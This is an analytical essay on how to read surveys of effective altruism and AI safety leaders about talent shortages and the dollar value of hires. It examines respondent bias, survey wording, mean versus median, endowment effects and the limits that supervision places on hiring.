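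It then contacted 20 people who worked at GiveWell or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended at some point. All had considered themselves primarily effective altruists before taking their jobs. Thirteen replied, and 11 of them (six working on animal welfare and five on poverty) compared all four of the movement's donation funds. The table shows their median estimate of each fund's cost-effectiveness, with the community fund set at 100.

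| Fund | Original leaders | Animal and poverty staff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term future | 167 | 100 | 100 |
| Community | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal welfare | 10 | 133 | 23 |
| Global health and development | 5 | 33 | 10 |

The extra respondents put animal welfare first. In the combined group, the long-term future fund lost its lead over the community fund, and the figures for the other two funds roughly doubled but stayed far behind. The share who thought the long-term future fund was the best of the four fell from 67 to 54 per cent.

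80,000 Hours took this as some evidence that leaders did favour the long-term future and community building, but stressed that the leaders could still be wrong. Its best argument was that nearly half of the animal and poverty staff thought the community or long-term future fund was the best, while nobody in the original sample who worked on the long-term future or movement building thought work on poverty or animals was even equally cost-effective. This is stronger evidence than the combined ranking, which depends on how many people 80,000 Hours happened to add to the original 27. But the added respondents came from the same movement and had probably read many of the same arguments. In a separate survey of 1,450 people who identified at least loosely with effective altruism, 41 per cent named poverty reduction as their top priority.

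The test also covered only some of the questions. 80,000 Hours published no skill votes from the extra group, so it's unclear whether operations would have stayed at the top. It did publish their ratings of how short their organisations were of talent and funding, and on this question who answered made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings from nine of them averaged 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding. The original leaders' averages, converted to the same scale, were 3.8 and 2.5.

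Who answered made a large difference to the estimated value of a hire. Six of the animal and poverty staff gave a median of $275,000 for keeping a recent senior hire for three years, compared with $3 million among the original leaders. For a junior hire, the medians were $37,500 and $450,000. Six answers are too few to establish a typical figure for animal and poverty charities, but the gap is more than tenfold, so an applicant to one of these charities has good reason not to use the leaders' figures, even apart from the flaws in the money questions themselves.

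### What respondents stood to gain

An employer who reports a shortage may attract more applicants. If there is no shortage, the employer loses little by exaggerating, but the applicants lose time applying. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 whether it could help them get the people or money they needed, one said that referrals would help, and another wrote "Send [us] names of awesome programmers!" The published results included invitations, at the top and bottom, for readers to get in touch about jobs at the same organisations.

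So some respondents plainly hoped to recruit through the organisation that was surveying them. That gave them a motive to exaggerate their needs, but nobody has tested whether they did. 80,000 Hours did measure the skew in the causes that respondents worked on. The surveyors also know that some people misread questions. For instance, when 80,000 Hours asked about the benefit of a larger pool of applicants, it meant the benefit to the world, but some respondents considered only their own organisation.

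Training organisations have a different interest, because a reported shortage helps them attract students and donations. MATS ended its 2026 report by saying it was accepting donations for its next programme. The report's claim that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring also suits MATS, which runs one. Its main finding, a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, is more credible than that claim because MATS produces junior researchers and so had less reason to want it to be true.

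Leaders also have reason to think highly of their own staff, because they chose them, and calling a recent hire nearly worthless would mean admitting a mistake. Most respondents in 2018 asked 80,000 Hours to anonymise their answers before sharing them with anyone. Anonymity removes much of the reason to impress readers, but it doesn't reduce leaders' wish to believe that they hired well.

David Moss, who wrote the 2024 report with Willem Sleegers, suspects something similar. In a comment under Rethink Priorities' report, he noted that surveyors had worded the questions about the value of a hire in several ways over the years and kept getting very high answers. If those answers are misleading, he guessed, the cause is more likely to be "factors like social desirability" (the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good) than confusion.

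Moss's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Confusion about wording should produce errors that change when the wording does, while a wish to sound appreciative of staff would push answers up in every version. But answers would also stay high if the hires really were that valuable, so the pattern can't show whether respondents were exaggerating. Moss offered his explanation only as a guess, and the report he co-wrote says the answers may partly reflect confusion.

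### How long they thought

Attendees at the 2024 forum had 30 minutes to complete the survey. The published results cover about 17 questions, several with many parts, so attendees had less than two minutes for each on average. One question asked what percentage of its money the whole movement should spend each year, and another asked how much money would make up for losing a person who might otherwise have joined.

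One respondent said that the survey "did feel pretty rushed for such difficult questions" and that many others had also found it very hard. Another, Jessica, felt underprepared and thought her answers would have been better with more time and a different setting. Both still found the results somewhat useful, particularly as a sign of the direction of people's thinking. Earlier surveys had the same problem. 80,000 Hours warned that many of the 2018 answers would be gut reactions, though others reflected years of thought, and an organiser of the 2019 survey said that most participants had probably decided their answers about causes very quickly.

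When leaders rush through a survey, their answers about their own recent hiring are probably less affected than their forecasts for the whole movement, because a leader who has spent six months trying to fill a post can recall that quickly.

Moss thought the questions were difficult mainly because of what the survey's commissioners wanted to know, less because of how Rethink Priorities had worded them. He liked the idea of having small working groups spend plenty of time on the hardest ones, though this would be costly and would draw on even fewer people. Jessica suggested asking for the same judgement in several ways to see whether the answers agreed. Moss agreed in principle, but respondents already found the survey too long. After the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours had considered interviewing fewer people in depth until it understood what they meant. The MATS interviews come closer to this.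 An interviewer can ask what a manager means by "senior", but readers then depend on the interviewer's summary.

### Why a second year of the same answer adds little

80,000 Hours said that it had more confidence in its 2017 survey because the 2018 results closely resembled it. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if the two surveys had been independent. 80,000 Hours had emailed the 2018 survey to the previous year's participants to fill gaps, and it acknowledged that reading the 2017 results might have primed respondents. It also said that people had widely discussed and largely accepted the earlier dollar figures. A leader who remembers that a senior hire was valued at a million dollars can start from that figure when answering the question again.

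Suppose a reader initially thinks a shortage is as likely to be real as not, and that a survey result is three times as likely if the shortage is real. One survey with that result raises her probability of a real shortage to 75 per cent. A second, fully independent survey with the same result raises it to 90 per cent. But if the second year's respondents would have repeated the first year's answer whether or not the shortage was real, her probability should stay at 75 per cent. The leader surveys fall between these two cases, because some respondents were new and the others could change their minds.

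Answers within a single survey can also depend on one another. Reese gave the example of two respondents who both favour the far future solely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many beings might live in it. Treating their answers as two separate votes would count the same argument twice. Reese suggested asking leaders to rate the arguments directly, or to report how much they were relying on their peers' opinions.

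For the same reason, a change between surveys can be more informative than agreement. Many of the 2018 respondents took part again in 2019, when votes for operations fell sharply. Priming by the previous survey would have kept those votes high, so it is unlikely to explain the fall, although new respondents may account for part of it.

### How employers' complaints compare with their vacancies

Labour economists have had the same trouble with much larger groups of employers. *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches* (Cappelli, 2015) describes how complaints about American workers' skills in a series of reports were driving much of the debate over labour and education policy. Many of the reports came from employers' associations, but independent and government bodies made similar claims, so self-interest can't fully explain the complaints.

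Two surveys of American manufacturers make an unusually good comparison. In 2011 the consultancy Deloitte and the National Association of Manufacturers reported that 74 per cent of manufacturers said a lack of skilled production workers had significantly harmed their ability to expand or become more productive. The respondents were not a random sample. Weaver and Osterman (2013) tried to measure the problem more directly in *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*. They randomly selected 2,700 plants with at least ten employees from a business database, matching the national mix of plant sizes. Their team telephoned each firm to find the right person to answer, usually a plant manager or someone in human resources, and put a $10 bill in each survey packet.

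Weaver and Osterman received 903 completed surveys, a response rate of 35.7 per cent after excluding ineligible plants, wrong addresses and unusable forms. That is little more than half the rate of the 2018 leader survey, but they had information about the plants that didn't reply. They found that plants with more than 100 employees were less likely to answer, and adjusted their figures for this. They also compared the workers at the plants with those in a government household survey and found similar average wages, $16.95 an hour at the plants and $16.49 in the household survey.

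Weaver and Osterman counted vacancies that had lasted three months or more for the workers most critical to production, rather than relying on managers' opinions about a shortage. About 76 per cent of plants had no such vacancies. They concluded that at most 16 to 25 per cent of plants showed signs of a possible skill shortage. Even this may be too high, because an employer can leave a post open for months while waiting for an extraordinary candidate.

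The contrast with 74 per cent is only partly between opinions and facts, because the same survey also asked for an opinion. The Economic Policy Institute reports that only 16.1 per cent of respondents called lack of access to skilled workers a major obstacle to greater financial success. The choice of respondents and the wording probably both contributed to the difference. A manager can also fill every post and still want better machinists, so some of the managers in the Deloitte survey may have been accurately describing a milder problem.

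Employers with high skill requirements didn't always struggle to hire, either. Plants that needed more advanced reading or mathematics had more long-term vacancies, but high-tech plants, which had some of the highest skill requirements, did not. Plants that reported paying less than the market rate had considerably more of their core jobs unfilled for months. *Skills Gaps* (Donovan and Stoll, 2022), a review for the US Congress, also mentions pay and working conditions as possible reasons for vacancies that people blame on missing skills.

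A research group looking for someone to set its agenda is very different from a factory whose typical vacancy attracts ten applicants and takes four weeks to fill. Vacancies may also understate a small organisation's needs, because it may not advertise a post until it has someone in mind. The manufacturing results therefore don't show that effective altruism or AI safety organisations exaggerate by a similar amount, but they do suggest better questions for the project manager to ask an employer that reports a shortage: how long the post has been open, how many people it has interviewed, and whether it has raised the salary.

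## Reading the dollar value put on a hire

A salary is one sign of how much an employer wants somebody, but the leader surveys contain a much larger figure. In 2018 the median leader wanted $3 million in compensation for losing a typical recent senior hire for three years. In 2024 leaders put the average value of hiring their first choice for a senior post, rather than their second, at about $455,000. The leaders were answering different questions, so the lower figure in 2024 doesn't show that organisations need people much less than they used to.

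### What leaders put a price on

In 2018 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money would make them indifferent to a typical recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The leaders gave one figure for a junior hire, such as a research assistant or events organiser, and one for a senior hire, which could mean a director of research or even the founder. The 2017 wording was slightly different, asking about a recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years.

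In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked three new questions. The first two concerned a typical hiring round at the leader's own organisation, and the third concerned the whole effective altruism (EA) community. Leaders said how much compensation would make them

- "indifferent about hiring your second most preferred applicant, rather than your most preferred applicant";
- "indifferent about that role not being filled";
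- indifferent "between the community gaining these funds and this person joining the EA community", where the person has the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire.

| What leaders priced | Junior, median | Junior, mean | Senior, median | Senior, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a recent hire for three years, 2017 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million | $8.2 million |
| Losing a recent hire for three years, 2018 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3 million | $7.4 million |
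| First choice over second choice, 2024 | $50,000 | $88,737 | $225,000 | $455,278 |
| Role filled over role unfilled, 2024 | – | $272,222 | – | $1.45 million |
| Comparable person joining the community, 2024 | – | $2.04 million | – | $7.31 million |

The 2017 means come from the figures 80,000 Hours reprinted a year later. Its original report gave slightly lower means, $1.2 million and $7.6 million. Rethink Priorities discusses the means in its text but shows the medians only in charts, so the medians appear here as dashes.

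All of these dollar values can apply to the same employee. Suppose a charity hires an analyst whose work is worth $200,000 a year after all costs, and the second-choice candidate's work would have been worth $150,000. People stay in the post for three years, and replacing someone takes a year.

- The first choice is worth $150,000 more than the second over three years.
- Leaving the post empty for three years would cost $600,000.
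- If the analyst left today, the charity would lose $200,000 in the year without her and another $100,000 over the two years with a weaker replacement, so $300,000. A leader who forgot about the replacement would say $600,000.
- If she spent 15 years in jobs like this one, her career would be worth $3 million to the community.

The price ranges from $150,000 to $3 million, while the charity's need for an analyst stays the same. The drop in the senior mean from $7.4 million to $455,278 is therefore not evidence that demand fell or that it held up. Rethink Priorities warns against the comparison for much the same reasons, because the older question was about losing an existing employee for three years, with nobody else able to employ them and without allowing for a replacement. Its own questions about roles don't specify a period, so one leader may have priced a year's work and another the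 hire's entire time in the job.

The words "or anyone" matter for applicants because they meant that leaders in 2017 and 2018 were putting a dollar value on losing a hire who would then not work anywhere. An engineer who turns down a charity normally works somewhere else, perhaps somewhere useful.

The 2024 figures for a person joining the community are close to the 2018 means, even though they cover a lifetime instead of three years. The figures could be consistent if leaders value the next few years much more than later ones, as they seemed to in 2018. Half of the leaders would then have given up two suitable hires in two years to get one immediately, which implies that they valued a hire about 41 per cent more for each year earlier the person arrived. At that rate, the first three years account for 64 per cent of the value of an endless career. But 80,000 Hours suspected that some respondents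 had misunderstood this question too, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

80,000 Hours added to the confusion by misdescribing its 2018 question. The summary at the top of the report says that organisations would forgo large donations to make the right person available "3 years earlier". That describes the value of gaining somebody new, whom the organisation would still have to train, but leaders were asked to price the loss of somebody they had already trained. The summary is closer to the 2017 wording, and a reader who stops there will think the organisations were offering $3 million for a newcomer.

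### The 2018 prices for AI safety and policy roles

80,000 Hours also wanted to put a dollar value on careers outside the surveyed organisations. Eighteen people answered its question about how much Open Philanthropy should "be willing to pay today to immediately add someone to the community" who could get a particular kind of job.

| Person added | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US government security official working on AI | $2.5 million | $11.83 million |
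| AI technical safety researcher | $2.5 million | $3.29 million |
| AI strategy researcher | $1.43 million | $3.95 million |
| China specialist about to start a public policy degree | $1 million | $2.13 million |
| Policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks | $950,000 | $1.6 million |

Except for the China specialist, these dollar values are for people who could already get the job. The technical researcher, for instance, could get hired at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The $2.5 million figure doesn't apply to a student who is considering the field and has perhaps a one in twenty chance of getting such a job.

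The answers also depend on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. 80,000 Hours thought some respondents pictured Open Philanthropy cutting other grants in the same areas that year, while others pictured it giving up the least useful dollar it would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. Someone picturing the second would put a much higher dollar value on the same researcher.

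### When to read the mean and when the median

Wherever the tables give both a mean and a median, the mean is well above the median because a few respondents named very large sums. Nine of the 27 people who put a dollar value on a senior hire in 2018 said $10 million or more. In 2017, leaving out a single answer lowered the mean for a senior hire from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. Since there were 24 respondents, that answer must have been about $100 million.

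The median and the mean can even move in opposite directions. Between 2017 and 2018 the median for a senior hire tripled, while the mean fell by a tenth. 80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar, which is fair, because when about 25 answers range from a few hundred thousand dollars to $20 million or more, the median can easily shift by a couple of million.

The mean is the right figure for estimating a total. Suppose five organisations value a new hire at $100,000, $150,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $4.25 million. The mean is $1 million and the median is $200,000. A funder who pays to place one person at each organisation gains five times the mean, or $5 million of value. If the funder multiplied the median by five instead, they would get only $1 million and might wrongly cancel the scheme.

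For an applicant with an offer from one of the five organisations, the median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical offer is worth, because she would be worth $300,000 or less at four of them. The mean would be her expected value only if she were equally likely to end up at any of the five. Once she knows which organisation made the offer, she can ask about that job instead of using either average.

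The specialist roles also rank differently depending on which average is used. AI strategy research is worth more than technical safety research by the mean but much less by the median. The government official is far ahead by the mean but level with the technical researcher by the median. With only 18 answers, one or two people can produce a mean as high as the official's $11.83 million. They may be right, but a reader choosing between these careers shouldn't treat their opinion as a consensus.

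### The formula for value-add

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, the article it published in May 2019 to clear up the confusion, sets out what a good answer would measure. Compared with not trying to hire at all,

value-add = extra impact − salary − management time − other costs.

All four terms are in dollars and cover the same three years. Extra impact is the additional good the organisation does. Management time includes recruitment and counts at its opportunity cost, which is the value of what the managers would have done instead. Other costs include changes to the organisation's culture. If somebody else would have taken the job, the hire's marginal value is roughly their value-add minus the other person's.

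80,000 Hours argued that answers in the millions weren't absurd, using the example of GiveWell, which directed $100 million a year to top charities. Suppose a new employee makes that money do 3 per cent more good, earns $100,000 a year and takes up management time worth $1 million a year. The value-add is $3 million − $100,000 − $1 million = $1.9 million a year, or $5.7 million over three years. But if the improvement is only 1 per cent, the value-add is minus $100,000 a year, and GiveWell would have done better not to hire. A leader with a couple of minutes to answer can't reliably tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent.

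It is also unclear how much leaders subtracted from their figures for the costs of a hire. In 2018, 80,000 Hours didn't ask respondents to consider what else their staff's time or the donors' money could have achieved, and it thinks the answers were too high as a result. The same doubt affects the 2024 survey, in which the median leader valued a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000 more than an empty post. Rethink Priorities points out that employing someone may cost about that much once tax, administration and managers' time are included, so hiring the second choice may often not be worthwhile. That follows if leaders gave the value of the candidate's work before costs, but if they had already subtracted the costs, $95,000 is a substantial gain.

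### Mistaken estimates

80,000 Hours gave four explanations for the high figures. The first, which it thought fairly likely, was that the figures were wrong. Some leaders may have mispredicted their own choice and would take the $3 million if it were really offered. Others may have correctly predicted that they would turn the money down, but be wrong to do so. It is easier to picture a colleague's absence than to think of how the rest of the team would adapt, what the managers would do with the time they got back, or what a few million dollars could pay for.

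Some mistakes would lower the figures. A leader may hesitate to tell donors that their money matters little compared with staff. A hurried respondent could also easily leave out the chance that a junior hire will later manage other people or take useful experience to another organisation. 80,000 Hours suspects that much of the value of junior staff comes from this.

Research on prices suggests one way mistakes could push the figures up instead. People usually demand more to give something up (their willingness to accept, or WTA) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay, or WTP). Economists call this gap the endowment effect. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites a 1990 experiment in which the median price people wanted for a coffee mug they owned was $7.12, while the median offer from people without one was $2.87.

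*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies of the gap between asking prices and offers. Across 201 experiments, the asking price was on average 7.2 times the offer, though the median ratio was 2.6. The average was 2.9 for ordinary goods such as mugs and pens, and 10.4 for public goods and others that people don't buy in shops. Ratios didn't differ significantly between experiments with real money and hypothetical ones, so the gap isn't just a result of careless answers to hypothetical questions.

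In the 2018 survey, leaders named an asking price for giving up an employee they already had. Losing an employee for three years is also very different from giving up an ordinary good. Dividing the $3 million median by 2.6 gives about $1.15 million, and dividing it by 10.4 gives about $290,000. Those would be huge reductions, but there are several reasons not to rely on them.

The endowment effect may be weak among charity leaders, because they act for others and weren't selling their own property. *Endowment effects within corporate agency relationships* reports an experiment in which people acting for a firm showed no significant endowment effect. *Endowment Effect* (2018), a report on three experiments, found that the effect shrank when participants traded for other people. But a charity's director probably chose the employee and sees her every day, and a laboratory task is unlikely to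 reproduce that attachment.

There is also no fixed ratio for converting an asking price into what someone would pay. Chapman, Dean and colleagues surveyed 4,000 American adults about lotteries with real rewards (*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*). They found the usual gap between the two amounts, but a person's asking price was at best weakly related to what the same person would pay. So a leader who would want $3 million to make up for losing an analyst might pay $2 million to hire her, or only $100,000.

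The gap need not be an error. Chapman and colleagues found little sign that it was connected to loss aversion, the traditional explanation, which is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020), in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, found that owning an item didn't change people's beliefs about its quality or its proper market price. Sellers seemed to be holding out for a good deal. Leaders could likewise name a sum they would be pleased with, instead of one that left them indifferent, without overrating their staff. Charles-Cadogan also lists a lack of substitutes among the proposed causes. An organisation with no other candidate able to run its finances may be right to refuse a million dollars.

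Other answers in the surveys suggest that the endowment effect explains only part of the high values. The question about Open Philanthropy was about paying to gain someone, and its medians still ranged from $950,000 to $2.5 million. The 2024 question about the community compared gaining a person with gaining money, and it had that year's highest averages. Both questions cover a person's whole future, so the comparison with 2018 is imperfect, but leaders clearly name large sums even when the question doesn't involve losing someone.

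### Large differences between hires

The second explanation is that some hires really are worth far more than others. 80,000 Hours gives an example with invented numbers, in which any hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time each year:

| Candidate | Output per year | Value-add per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces 36 per cent more than B but has five times the value-add. In practice their costs differ too, because an independent employee may need hardly any supervision while a poor fit can take up a manager's whole week.

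An organisation that hires a couple of people a year is also choosing from the top of its pool, where the gap between one candidate and the next is larger than in the middle. If the heights of 100 people follow a bell curve, the tallest and second tallest differ by about as much as the 36th and 50th. Some people who study productivity have argued that one researcher can produce a hundred times as much as another. If so, the gaps between top candidates will be larger for research than for height.

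If this is the main reason for the high prices, they are accurate, but they apply to particular people. If Candidate C read that the last hire was worth $50,000 a year after costs, it would be a bad mistake to assume that she would be too. Whether leaders can tell A from B while both are still applicants is a separate problem.

### Organisations with little use for more money

The third explanation has nothing to do with the employee. Leaders gave their answers as donations to their own organisation, so the price depends on how much good another donation would do there:

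price = good done by the hire ÷ good done by an extra dollar.

Suppose an employee would do $300,000 worth of good over three years at either of two organisations. The first is short of money and does a dollar's worth of good with each extra dollar, so it would want $300,000 to make up for losing her. The second can already raise whatever it needs, so an extra dollar sits in the bank and does ten cents' worth of good. It would want $3 million, ten times as much, even though she would do the same work at both.

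Now suppose she has an offer from the second organisation, but could stay at a bank and donate $150,000 a year, or $450,000 over three years. If she gave the money to the second organisation, it would do only $45,000 worth of good, so she should take the job. But if she gave it to the first, it would do $450,000 worth, which is more than she would achieve in the job. The $3 million figure is correct, but it would lead her to the wrong choice because it only compares the job with donating to the second organisation.

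The second organisation's leader could have avoided this if they had considered passing the compensation on to the first organisation, where each dollar would do a dollar's worth of good. The price would then fall back to $300,000. 80,000 Hours expected that respondents had often overlooked this possibility.

Staff at animal welfare and poverty charities put low dollar values on hires in 2018. The six who answered gave a mean of $238,333 for a senior hire, so none of them can have named as much as $1.5 million. Ease of fundraising could be part of the reason, though their funding ratings are some evidence against it. Staff at these charities rated themselves about as short of funding as the original leaders did, and their rating should have been higher if money had been much more useful to them. But the groups were small and the ratings vague.

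### Hiring costs already paid

When someone has worked at an organisation for two years, the employer has already spent the time needed to find them. If finding someone takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000 (again, a figure 80,000 Hours made up), that employee is worth $100,000 more to the employer than an equally able person it would still have to find.

In practice, hiring can take much more than a month. Luke Muehlhauser wrote that in its 2018 search for research analysts, Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell who would fit until about two months into an in-person trial, even after a long application process. Search, selection and training also have to happen one after another, which can take over a year, and if the new person doesn't work out, the organisation has to start again. This helps explain how leaders could put a high dollar value on keeping someone without rushing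 to hire another.

The person who wrote the 2018 question at first defended it in the comments under 80,000 Hours' October 2018 post, arguing that leaders can say what they think of an employee now but struggle to remember what they expected before they hired her, or to forecast how the next search will go. The writer later conceded that the framing was "probably a mistake", because readers hadn't realised how much a proven employee's value differs from a new one's.

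Another commenter thought 80,000 Hours was still giving the numbers too much weight. 80,000 Hours had called them most relevant to people with a job offer, but even at that stage managers have yet to spend much of the time needed to train a new hire and build trust, and a donor doesn't take up that time. Suppose a hire would generate $1 million, but the managers could generate $950,000 by spending the same time on something else. Hiring then leaves the organisation only $50,000 better off, so an applicant who could donate more than that should probably donate instead.

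Someone at 80,000 Hours replied that if you subtract every alternative, all actions except the very best come out at zero or less. That is true, but the commenter was subtracting only the managers' time, which the 2019 formula also subtracts. A better reply was that donations that pay for new staff take up the same managers' time. The commenter answered that, in recent experience, extra money had mostly gone to other things, such as higher salaries, advertising and grants to other groups. An applicant comparing a job with earning to give therefore needs to know what the organisation would do with her donation.

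80,000 Hours then drafted a question that would avoid several of these problems. In it, a genie offers either to create a new applicant, who is better than the next best by as much as the last hire seemed to be before she started, or to give a sum of money to any organisations the leader chooses. Both options are gains, the money can go where it is most useful, and the applicant hasn't yet proved herself. 80,000 Hours had not tested the question and admitted that each extra condition made it harder to answer by intuition.

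### A check on the 2024 answers

In a comment on Rethink Priorities' report, Vasco checked whether the 2024 averages were consistent with each other. If a hire's contribution in each role is the difference in value between the first- and second-choice candidates, a lifetime contribution of $2.04 million implies about 40 roles for a typical junior hire. The figure for a senior hire is 16. If each junior role lasts three years and each senior role ten, those careers would last 121 and 161 years.

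Vasco used $50,737 for the junior gap, but the report now gives $88,737. With the updated figure, the junior hire goes through about 23 roles in 69 years, which is less absurd but still too long. The senior result doesn't change.

David Moss replied that he and his co-author had compared the lifetime value with the value of having the role filled at all. The median ratio was about five for both junior and senior hires, which is a believable number of jobs. Dividing the means gives about 7.5 for junior hires and 5 for senior ones. Moss added that people may become more productive after their first role, or do useful things outside their jobs. Vasco still objected that the usual alternative to a hire is a slightly weaker candidate, and rarely an empty post, so leaders were probably overrating extra people compared with extra money.

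The disagreement is about what happens to the second-choice candidate. If that person finds an equally useful job elsewhere, the community has gained a whole extra worker, and Moss's comparison is right. If they go back to an unrelated job, the community has gained only the difference in value between the two candidates, as Vasco assumed. Moss's reply shows that the answers can be consistent, but not that $2 million is a good estimate, especially where many rejected candidates leave the field.

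### Which decisions the figures could inform

Each figure would be useful to somebody if it were accurate.

| Figure | Decision |
|---|---|
| Losing a recent hire for three years | Whether that employee should leave in order to earn to give for the same organisation |
| First choice over second choice | Whether the first choice should accept the job or leave it to the second choice |
| Role filled over role unfilled | Whether an organisation should fill a post or leave it empty |
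| Comparable person joining the community | How much a funder should spend on bringing people into the movement |
| Open Philanthropy's price for a specialist | How much a funder should spend on attracting or training such specialists |

The last two are decisions for funders. Rethink Priorities works through one of them. A project that brings in one person a year who would otherwise never have joined, and who is as good as a typical junior hire, would seem to justify a budget of $2 million. A project with a 10 per cent chance of doing so would seem to justify $200,000. Rethink Priorities adds in a footnote that a funder might lower these sums to allow for risk, or for what else the money and staff could achieve.

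80,000 Hours found the 2018 figures of little use to job seekers. It thought they mattered most to the organisations' most recent hires, because they gave those hires some reason not to quit and donate to their employer instead. The figures mattered second most to people choosing between working for an organisation and donating to it. Even for them, 80,000 Hours took a very high figure mainly as a hint to consider giving to another project that needed the money more.

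It advised everyone else not to rely on the numbers, because nobody knew how much each of the four explanations contributed. Someone deciding whether to take a job would do better to consider how much good the organisation does, how well the job suits her, and what skills and contacts she would gain.

An applicant with an offer can get a more relevant figure than any in the surveys. Vasco suggested that people considering earning to give ask the recruiter the question about the first and second choice, since the answer varies so much between roles and organisations. The recruiter has an interest in flattering the applicant and may not want to name a sum, but has at least met both candidates and can say whether the second choice could do the job.

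## Telling a need for a skill from room for one more hire

Few people who read these surveys have a job offer, and employers reject most of those who apply. In October 2018, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that organisations which placed a very high value on their recent hires were sometimes turning away candidates who looked qualified. Ball (2025) wrote in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that she had applied for about 25 jobs between January and July, and that each had attracted hundreds of candidates (one had more than 1,200). Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money and exceptional applicants didn't just create more jobs.

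The employers and the applicants can both be right. A survey records how much organisations value a kind of person on average, while an applicant needs to know how much one more such person would add.

### Two supervisors and a ninth junior

Suppose a research group has two senior researchers, who can each supervise four juniors. A junior with a supervisor adds 100 units of value a year. One without a supervisor adds nothing, because nobody steers her towards useful experiments or catches her mistakes. The group already has eight juniors, so the average value of a junior is 100 units. A ninth would have no supervisor, so her marginal value would be zero. A third senior researcher would make room for four more juniors, who would add 400 units a year on top of the value of her own research.

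Now forty able graduates apply, and the group rejects them all. When a surveyor asks what a junior researcher is worth, the director truthfully answers 100 units. A graduate who reads this answer will think the group lost 100 units by rejecting her, when it lost nothing.

The forty graduates are also part of the reason the group wants a third senior so much. She is worth 400 units only if juniors are ready to take the places she opens. Without them, she would add only her own research. A long queue for junior jobs is therefore not evidence that employers have invented the shortage of senior people.

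Other hires would be worth something in between:

| Next person hired | Value added per year |
|---|---|
| A junior who needs a supervisor | 0 |
| A junior who can work alone | 100 |
| A manager who frees each senior to supervise one more junior | 200 |
| A senior who can supervise four juniors | 400 |

In practice, supervisors usually run short of time gradually. If a senior with four juniors takes on a fifth, all five get less help. Suppose the four each produced 100 units before. If output falls to 85 each, the five produce 425 units, so the group gains only 25 from a newcomer who produces 85 herself. If output falls to 75 each, the five produce 375 units, 25 fewer than the four did without her. MATS found many technical AI safety organisations in roughly this position in late 2025.

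### What limits hiring capacity

Hiring capacity is the number of new people an organisation can select, train and supervise in a given period. GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, from 2013, explains why money alone doesn't increase it. GiveWell was short of staff and had the money to hire, but it said that hiring more people to research more charities could easily reduce how much it got done. Recruiting and training use up senior staff time now, in return for a chance of more capacity later.

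A new analyst saves her managers time only once they can rely on her work. GiveWell ran into serious problems after relying on unchecked work, so it began training and evaluating people heavily early on. It also rarely assigned work that its senior staff hadn't already done themselves, because they needed to know what a good result looked like. A lack of suitable assignments sometimes held up hiring. 80,000 Hours adds that even a generally capable newcomer can make a serious mistake through inexperience, so many projects keep new staff away from high-stakes tasks for a long time.

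Selection is slow too. GiveWell found that CVs and interviews of an hour or two predicted very little. Some outstanding employees had looked borderline on paper, and some apparent stars turned out to be a poor fit. GiveWell came to depend on referrals and trial periods, which take up staff time. Six to twelve months or more could pass between the start of a search and the new employee's first day, and the work might have changed by then.

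A bad hire can also do more harm than leaving a post unfilled. 80,000 Hours warned that one disgruntled employee can demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good ones. Suppose a good hire adds 100 units of value and a bad one subtracts 200. A candidate with a 70 per cent chance of working out has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units, so hiring her is just worthwhile. At 60 per cent, her expected value is minus 20, so the organisation should reject her, even if she rightly believes she would probably do well.

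An organisation may also turn down good applicants because it wants to grow slowly. Y Combinator, a training programme for start-ups, had advised 80,000 Hours to hire slowly, and most of the organisations in 80,000 Hours' surveys had fewer than 30 staff. When a team grows from 10 people to 20, the number of possible pairs of colleagues rises from 45 to 190, and any pair can misunderstand each other or fall out. An organisation of 25 that limits its growth to 20 per cent a year can add five people that year, so if 15 applicants are good enough, it will reject ten of them.

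Whether an organisation can afford to hire depends on its future funding as well as the money it has in the bank. GiveWell decided how hard to recruit by looking at the funding it expected over the next several years, because it hoped new staff would stay that long. A donation it could count on every year was far more useful for planning recruitment than one that might not recur.

GiveWell offered little evidence beyond its own experience, since it couldn't discuss individual employees in public, and an employer facing complaints about slow hiring has a motive to make hiring sound difficult. But it wrote this two years before Todd's argument about talent gaps, so it wasn't trying to explain away a survey. GiveWell said it had much less trouble hiring contractors for bookkeeping and simple web development, because it knew what good work looked like and could judge candidates from their past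 jobs. Someone with such a skill can take a reported need more literally than a would-be research analyst. 80,000 Hours also suggested looking at larger employers, such as government agencies and established foundations, which can train many people at once.

### High bars and fixed places

A commenter on the 2018 post proposed dividing the jobs into two classes. In the first, organisations focused on the long-term future, or the wider field around them, would take everyone who cleared a certain bar. People who clear it could run a research group, manage an organisation's operations or offer real expertise in a subject. They put little strain on managers, because they either manage others or already know what they are doing. The bar is very high, even compared with the able people already in effective altruism, and someone a few years out of university will find these skills hard to develop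 and harder to demonstrate.

In the second class, more people could plausibly do the job, but they need training and close management. Even a leader who did nothing else couldn't supervise dozens of them, so most good candidates will miss out, however many apply. The commenter called the two classes "senior" and "junior", but admitted that the labels fit imperfectly.

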